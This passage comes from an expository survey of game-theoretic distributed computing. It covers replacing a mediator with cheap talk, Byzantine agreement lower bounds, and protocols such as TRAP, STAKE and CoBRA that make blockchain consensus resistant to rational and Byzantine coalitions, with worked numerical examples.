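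Suppose the players instead broadcast their shares simultaneously. Take the polynomial 2x + 1 modulo 5, which gives the secret 1 and the shares 3, 0 and 2. Player 3 adds 2 to the true share and sends 4. Player 1 computes 2·3 − 0 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5, using player 2's share, and 4·3 + 2·4 = 20, which is 0 modulo 5, using player 3's. Player 1 knows that someone lied, but not who. Player 3 has received two genuine shares and knows the secret, so punishment comes too late. The lie succeeds if player 1 trusts player 3, but if player 1 would trust player 2 instead, player 2 can gain from a similar lie.

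Adding rounds doesn't help if their number is limited. There must then be a first round by the end of which all three players are certain to know the secret. In some run, at least one of them, say player 1, doesn't know it when that round begins. Player 1 must learn it from the messages players 2 and 3 send in that round, so one of them can lie by sending what they would have sent if the secret had been different. The liar receives the others' true messages in the same round and no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

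For larger groups, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern divide the players into three blocks of at most k + t, and each block acts as one player. Halpern and Teague's theorem about a known last round depended on iterated deletion, whereas this theorem rules out even a Nash equilibrium. It also shows that Ben-Porath's 2003 three-player protocol cannot work in general, because the protocol takes a fixed number of rounds.

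### Turning a mediator into a Byzantine agreement protocol

Another lower bound is that without a punishment strategy, n > 3k + 3t is necessary even if small errors are acceptable, unless the players have extra tools such as broadcast or cryptography. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern construct a game in which any replacement for the mediator would solve a Byzantine agreement problem that has no solution.

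This example again has three players, with k = 1 and t = 0. Each player has a random bit and declares themselves good or bad, and good players also output a bit. The outcome is a success if at least two good players output the same bit, which must be their starting bit if they all started with the same one. On success, those players get 1 and everyone else gets 0. On failure, bad players get 16 and good players get 0.

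With a mediator who collects the bits and announces the majority, any two players who obey will succeed, so nobody gains by being bad. If the players only talk, any two good players have to reach agreement whatever the third does. This is Byzantine agreement with one traitor among three. Suppose a protocol could achieve it for players A, B and C:

1. A is the traitor, and B and C both have 0. They must decide on 0.
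2. B is the traitor, A has 1 and C has 0. B can make everything look to C as it did in case 1, so C decides on 0. A must agree, and so also decides on 0.
3. C is the traitor, and A and B both have 1. They must decide on 1. But C can make everything look to A as it did in case 2, so A decides on 0.

The contradiction shows that no such protocol exists. In any protocol, even a randomised one, some player can cause a failure with probability at least 1/6. In the game, that player has an expected payoff of at least 16/6, or about 2.7, from being bad, compared with 1 from being good.

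Byzantine agreement takes the traitors as given, but players in a game choose whether to misbehave. For this argument to work, the payoffs must therefore make misbehaving worthwhile when players can prevent agreement, but not when a mediator makes that impossible.

A version of the game with a punishment strategy shows why the designer has to know the payoffs when n is at most 3k + 3t. Every protocol with a finite average running time has some chance of failing to reach agreement. However small this chance is, a large enough reward for failure makes disruption worthwhile, so no single protocol can work for all payoffs.

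These lower bounds show only that some game has an equilibrium that cheap talk cannot reproduce. Many other games with the same n, k and t do not have this problem. For example, when n = 5 and k = 2, n is below 3k, so some games need a protocol of unlimited length, but the signed 3-out-of-5 protocol at the start of this section is 2-resilient and takes one round. The thresholds are therefore a guarantee when n, k and t meet them, and a designer whose game falls short of them has reason to examine it more closely.

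### Messages that may take arbitrarily long

All these protocols proceed in synchronous rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* shows that players can replace a mediator on an asynchronous network if there are enough of them. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern originally expected this to be impossible.

Assigning probabilities to message delays is hard, so the paper models timing with a scheduler that decides when messages arrive and when players move. The scheduler must eventually deliver every message. The players' joint strategy must be an equilibrium whatever the scheduler does, a condition game theorists call ex post equilibrium.

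| Condition | Accuracy | Punishment strategy | Largest pairs (k,t) for n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | Exact | Not needed | (1,0), (0,1) |
| n > 3k + 3t | Within ε | Not needed | (2,0), (1,1), (0,2) |
| n > 3k + 4t | Exact | Needed | (2,0), (0,1) |
| n > 2k + 3t | Within ε | Needed | (3,0), (1,1), (0,2) |

The exact protocols need k + t more players than their synchronous counterparts. Without a punishment strategy, a player cannot safely wait for more than n − k − t messages, because the rest may never come. The missing messages may all be from honest players who are slow, so k + t of the messages that arrive may still be false. Correcting them requires n − k − t > 3(k + t), that is, n > 4k + 4t.

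On such a network, the players may also wait forever without making a move in the underlying game. The rules can set a default move for this case, or, in an approach due to Aumann and Hart, players can leave a kind of will with instructions for what to do if the conversation never ends. Protocols that rely on punishment use these wills to have an honest player carry out the punishment if a message the player is waiting for never arrives. The protocol has to ensure that either all the honest players finish or none do, since the punishment may fail if only some carry it out. With default moves, a punishment strategy helps only if the default is a punishment.

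Geffner and Halpern proved that n > 4k + 4t is the best possible general bound for exact implementation without punishment. If n is at most 4k + 4t but greater than k + t + 1, some mediator cannot be implemented this way. In part of their proof, four players want to compute the majority of their bits, and one of them may be malicious. The scheduler delays player 4 until the others have finished. Player 3 can then make players 1 and 2 output 1 even though all four players have a 0. Geffner and Halpern left open whether n > 3k + 4t is also the best possible bound when there is a punishment strategy.

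### Threats that players would carry out

Nash equilibrium allows threats that nobody would want to carry out, and k-resilience and (k,t)-robustness have the same weakness. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives the example of someone who threatens to destroy the world unless they are paid a dollar. Paying is part of a Nash equilibrium, although the threat is not credible. A punishment strategy that hurts the punishers may also lack credibility.

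*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) studies k-resilient sequential equilibria, in which no coalition of up to k players expects to gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points reached only after someone has already deviated. A coalition's expectations depend on its beliefs about what has happened so far. These beliefs must be the limit of those that players would form if everyone made every possible mistake with a small probability, as that probability goes to zero.

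The difficulty arises when a coalition notices that someone else has deviated. Suppose four players each choose a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if at least three different numbers are chosen, and 1 otherwise. A mediator randomly assigns each player a different number. If everyone else obeys, a player can't gain by deviating, because the other three have already chosen three different numbers. Now suppose the players replace the mediator with cheap talk, and player 4 receives a message that makes no sense. If player 4 concludes that two of the others may have chosen the same number, player 4 could gain by copying that number. For instance, if the others choose 1, 1 and 2, and player 4 also chooses 1, everyone gets a payoff of 1.

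The solution is to give every coalition what the paper calls k-paranoid beliefs. Its members assume that anyone who broke the rules sent false messages only to them, and that the outsiders were honest with one another. In the example, player 4 then believes that the other three still have different numbers, and so has no reason to deviate. Because the protocol withstands k deviators, a coalition with these beliefs expects the outsiders to finish correctly whatever the coalition does.

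With such beliefs, players can replace any mediator in a k-resilient sequential equilibrium if n > 3k, or n > 4k on an asynchronous network, provided the mediator chooses each combination of moves with a probability that is a rational number. These are the same bounds as for Nash equilibrium, so credibility requires no extra players. For k = 1 on a synchronous network, four players are enough, whereas an earlier result by Gerardi needed five.

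The beliefs are mathematically consistent but not necessarily plausible. A player who receives a garbled message might reasonably suspect that others received one too, and the theorem doesn't show that the protocol remains stable among players who think this way. The theorem also covers only selfish coalitions and doesn't allow for t faulty players.

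## Rational coalitions in consensus protocols

Computer scientists devised Byzantine fault tolerance for consensus, in which n players each start with a value and have to settle on one of them. A consensus protocol must meet three conditions:

- Agreement: no two players who follow the protocol decide on different values.
- Validity: the value they decide on is one that some player started with.
- Termination: every player who follows the protocol eventually decides.

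Consensus with unsigned messages requires n > 3t, as in the Byzantine generals problem. Signatures relax this limit if players know the maximum message delay, but not under partial synchrony, where a maximum exists but the players don't know it.

Suppose six of 19 players are Byzantine. These six may never reply, so each player has to be able to decide after hearing from 13 players, including itself. Any two groups of 13 share at least seven members, so at least one honest player belongs to both and won't support two different values. With seven Byzantine players, the shared members could all be Byzantine, and they could get six honest players to decide on one value and the other six on another.

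This argument assumes that the other 13 players are obedient. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues dropped that assumption in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), for services that no single organisation controls. Their BAR model has Byzantine players, altruistic players (who follow the protocol even against their own interest) and rational players. They used it to build BAR-B, a backup service whose users store one another's data. It tolerates some Byzantine users and any number of rational ones. Its core is a replicated state machine, a group of computers that keep identical records by agreeing on the order of requests. But Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues point out in *CoBRA* (2025) that work in this tradition usually assumes that rational players act alone.

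### When players care which value wins

Coalitions can manipulate a consensus protocol without breaking any of its visible rules. Suppose three players each have a random bit, announce it and adopt the majority. Players 1 and 2 both want the result to be 1. If everyone is honest, the result is 1 half the time. If both always announce 1, the result is always 1. This satisfies validity unless all three true bits are 0, so the pair gets a valid 1 with probability 7/8.

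Afek, Harel and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus in Equilibrium*, ask which protocols can withstand coalitions of all players but one. They assume that nobody prefers a failed consensus to a successful one, and they count a deviation only if every coalition member gains, as in the all-gain version of k-resilience. For two possible values, they prove that the result must be the exclusive or of all the inputs. Three players are enough to show why:

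1. Whatever players 1 and 2 announce, a 1 must come out with the same probability. Otherwise they would choose the announcement that suits them best.
2. If both announce 0 and player 3 has a 0, validity requires the result 0. This happens half the time. By the same argument, two announced 1s lead to a 1 at least half the time. So each value must have probability exactly 1/2.
3. If both announce 0 and player 3 has a 1, the result must therefore be 1.
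4. If they announce 0 and 1 and player 3 has a 0, there is again a single 1, so the result is 1. If player 3 has a 1, it must be 0 to keep the probabilities equal.

With two 1s and a 0, the protocol adopts the minority value. This is a strange way to reach consensus, but it makes both outcomes equally likely from the coalition's point of view. Lying about one's bit and privately correcting for the lie doesn't help, because the players care which value the protocol adopts and player 3's bit is still unknown.

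The protocol works only if n is odd. If four players all have a 1, for example, the exclusive or of their inputs is 0, which none of them started with. The inputs must also be uniformly random, and players must commit to their own inputs before learning anyone else's. Afek and colleagues show that coalitions of up to n − 2 players can be tolerated for any n.

With three possible values, no protocol withstands n − 1 conspirators. Consider the case where three players have inputs 0, 1 and 2. If the players with 0 and 1 conspire, the third player's input must make each result equally likely. By the reasoning in step 3, a third input of 0 gives the result 1 and a third input of 1 gives the result 0, so a third input of 2 must give the result 2. But if the players with 0 and 2 conspire, the same argument requires the result to be 1, which is a contradiction because the three inputs are the same.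 The impossibility therefore also holds for the stricter 2006 definition.

Like 7-out-of-7 secret sharing, the exclusive-or protocol is resilient but not immune, because one player can prevent a decision by sending nothing. Afek and colleagues' assumption about preferences rules out a player who would do this.

### Paying a conspirator to betray the rest

The players in a blockchain repeatedly agree on the next block of transactions. Some want consensus to fail, because a coalition that gets two groups to accept different blocks can spend the same coins in both. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) cites double spending of $5.6 million on Ethereum Classic in 2020.

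Even protocols that need to handle only crashes are vulnerable to rational players. With 19 players, such a protocol can tolerate nine crashes by letting players decide after hearing from ten. One rational player can then cause disagreement by supporting one value with nine honest players and another value with the other nine. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) proves that under partial synchrony no consensus protocol withstands k rational players and t crashes if k + 2t ≥ n, unless it gives some of the conspirators a reason to betray the others. The paper also shows that a protocol that tolerates s Byzantine players can instead tolerate s rational players and s crashes, so a 19-player protocol that tolerates six Byzantine players can handle six rational players and six crashes.

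An ordinary punishment strategy relies on players outside the coalition. In a baiting strategy, at least m of the punishers are coalition members who do better by exposing the others than by staying with them. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli compare this to a reduced sentence for a criminal who helps the police catch the rest of a gang. They prove that, under partial synchrony, a protocol with n players in total needs a baiting strategy to withstand k rational and t Byzantine players when n ≤ 3(k + t).

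Their TRAP protocol requires a deposit from each player and works as follows:

1. The players run a consensus protocol with signed messages, which gives a provisional decision. If two groups reach different decisions, at least a third of the players must have signed conflicting messages.
2. Each player broadcasts an encrypted commitment. It contains either the provisional decision or proof that others signed conflicting messages.
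3. The players broadcast lists of the commitments they have received, and then the keys to open their own.
4. If proof of fraud comes to light, the players randomly choose one baiter who committed in time. The baiter receives a reward, the other culprits lose their deposits, and everyone adopts one of the two provisional decisions or merges them.

The encryption prevents the other conspirators from seeing a betrayal and rushing to claim the reward themselves.

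Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove (k,t)-robustness, in its all-gain version and up to a small cryptographic error, for

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

With 19 players, this allows k = 6 and t = 3, since both expressions equal 18. The protocol thus tolerates nine deviators, three more than the classical limit, but only if at least six of them are rational. (The paper's own example, with n = 7, k = 1 and t = 2, doesn't satisfy the bound, because 3/2 + 6 = 7.5. Two rational players and one Byzantine player would.)

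Suppose these nine players can steal at most 300. In the worst case, the Byzantine players give up their shares, so each rational player gets 50. The coalition splits the ten honest players into two groups of five. Each group and the coalition together have 14 members, one more than they need for a decision, so it takes two baiters to stop the attack. The theorem then requires a deposit of more than 20 and a reward of six deposits. With a deposit of 21 and a reward of 126, a rational coalition member faces these payoffs:

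| Other members who bait | Joining the attack | Baiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | No reward |
| 1 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 2 | −21 | 28 |
| 5 | −21 | 3.5 |

If one other player also baits, for example, a baiter has an even chance of winning 126 or losing 21. The lost deposits always cover the reward, so a coalition of rational players can't profit by staging an attack and then exposing itself.

The table also shows a weakness. All six attacking is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone baiter can't stop the attack and gets no reward. Each member then gets 50, compared with 3.5 if they all bait. Two members could still gain 2.5 each by baiting together, but if the coalition could attack again, they would give up their shares of all later attacks.

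In *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024), Srivastava and Gujar make this objection to using baiting for repeated consensus. In their second equilibrium, the coalition attacks in every round and dissolves for good if anyone baits. They prove that this equilibrium exists when k > 2 + t₀ − t, where t₀ is the classical limit. The example meets this condition, since 6 > 2 + 6 − 3. They argue that rational players would prefer this equilibrium to the safe one.

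Their alternative, pRFT, relies on honest players to collect evidence, so it doesn't need to pay anyone for betrayal. They state that it works under partial synchrony for t < n/4 and k + t < n/2, if rational players profit only from disagreement. They also prove that no protocol works for coalitions of between a third and a half of the players if rational players profit from stalling. For example, if seven of 19 players stay silent, the remaining 12 are one too few for a decision, and nobody can tell the silent players from players who have crashed.

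### A colluding majority

*STAKE*, a paper from October 2026, presents a protocol meant to protect a blockchain against a coalition of almost two thirds of the players. The protocol needs only ⌊n/3⌋ + 1 honest players under partial synchrony. With 19 players, seven have to be honest, while six may be Byzantine and six rational.

The Byzantine players move first and either attack or do nothing. If they attack, they invite the rational players to join and may offer them the Byzantine share of the loot as a bribe. The rational players then simultaneously choose to collude or betray. As in TRAP, betrayers pretend to join, collect conflicting signatures and reveal them after an encrypted commitment. But here all valid betrayers share the reward equally and get their own stakes back.

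Each player has a stake s, which the protocol can confiscate, and liquid funds ℓ, which the player can try to spend twice. To double-spend, the attackers must cut the honest players off from one another. The paper represents the network as a disk and assumes that separating the honest players takes two cuts, each of which succeeds with probability p. It treats attacks that spend the money three or more times as rare enough to ignore.

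If f Byzantine attackers lose their stakes and all k rational players betray, each betrayer receives fs/k. If they all collude without a bribe, each expects p²ℓ from double spending and loses s. Betraying is therefore better if

fs/k > p²ℓ − s, or s/ℓ > kp²/(f + k).

If the Byzantine players also give their loot to the rational players, the gain from colluding rises to p²ℓ(1 + f/k), and the condition becomes s/ℓ > p². With f = k = 6, p = 0.1 and ℓ = 1,000, the stake must exceed 5 without these bribes and 10 with them. At a stake of 12, each rational player receives 12 if they all betray the coalition and 8 if they all collude. The coalition therefore has no reason to prefer the attacking equilibrium, an improvement on the TRAP example.

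These low stakes depend on p being small. The paper argues that splitting a network is hard because its authors know of no successful double spending against Bitcoin since 2013. But protocols for partial synchrony are supposed to work even when an attacker controls the delays. If the attacker can always split the network, p is 1 and each player has to stake more than 1,000 instead of 10. The guarantee therefore holds only on average, over attacks that usually fail, whereas the classical limit of six Byzantine players holds for every pattern of delays.

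### Profits larger than the deposit

Both protocols also assume a limit on what an attack can earn. TRAP's deposits are based on a maximum total gain, which Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli say may be as large as the market value of the whole system. If the coalition in the example could steal 600 instead of 300, each rational member's share would be 100, and none of them would bait for 52.5. To restore the incentive, each player would have to deposit more than 40. The 19 deposits would then total more than 760, which exceeds what the coalition could steal.

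*STAKE* considers only bribes that come from the loot. Suppose a rival business pays each rational player b to collude, whether or not the attack succeeds. With the stake of 12 above, betraying is worth only 4 more than colluding, so any b above 4 is enough. To resist the bribe, the stake must satisfy

s > p²ℓ + bk/(f + k).

For b = 100, it has to exceed 60 instead of 10. An attacker could also profit by betting that the currency will lose value, and the designer may be unable to estimate that gain. The classical bound does not require this estimate, because it limits only the number of bribed players, here six out of 19.

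Even a very large deposit won't deter attackers who can withdraw it before it is confiscated. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, consider three equal groups, one of which is malicious. Messages between the two honest groups are delayed for a long time, and the malicious group tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. Each honest group has to proceed without the other, so they confirm conflicting transactions. By the time they find out, the attackers have sold their stakes. Budish and colleagues prove that confiscation therefore can't deter attackers with at least a third of the stake if message delays have no known bound. With a known bound, it can work against attackers with less than two thirds.

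Avarikioti and colleagues extend this impossibility to coalitions of rational and Byzantine players, assuming that users accept a transaction based on a certificate, without watching the protocol. *STAKE* claims to avoid the result by requiring a large enough stake relative to liquid funds. However, one of their theorems applies regardless of stake size whenever there are at least half as many Byzantine players as honest ones, which covers *STAKE*'s case of six Byzantine and seven honest players. The two results differ because *STAKE* treats a split network as unlikely, while Avarikioti and colleagues require safety in every possible run. Their theorem also rules out TRAP's seven-player example, which has two Byzantine and four honest players.

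The CoBRA protocol assumes a known bound on delays and limits how much money can change hands before a conflict would be detected. If each player stakes D, an honest player normally approves transactions worth at most D in that period. With 19 players, six Byzantine and six rational players could show a different block to each of the seven honest ones, because their 12 signatures plus that honest player's make the 13 required. They could then spend the same D seven times, stealing 6D. Even if the rational players keep all of it, each gains D but loses its stake of D.

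The cap can be lifted when signatures from more than about five sixths of the players show that most honest players support the same chain. Over 99% of a million consecutive blocks on the Cosmos network met this condition, so the cap would rarely slow payments.

CoBRA caps how much attackers can steal, but not how much someone else might pay them. In the seven-way split, the stolen funds only just offset the lost stakes, so any outside payment makes the attack profitable. Avarikioti and colleagues exclude such payments by assuming that rational players don't trust promises from outside the ledger. A contract on another blockchain that automatically paid the conspirators could make those promises credible.
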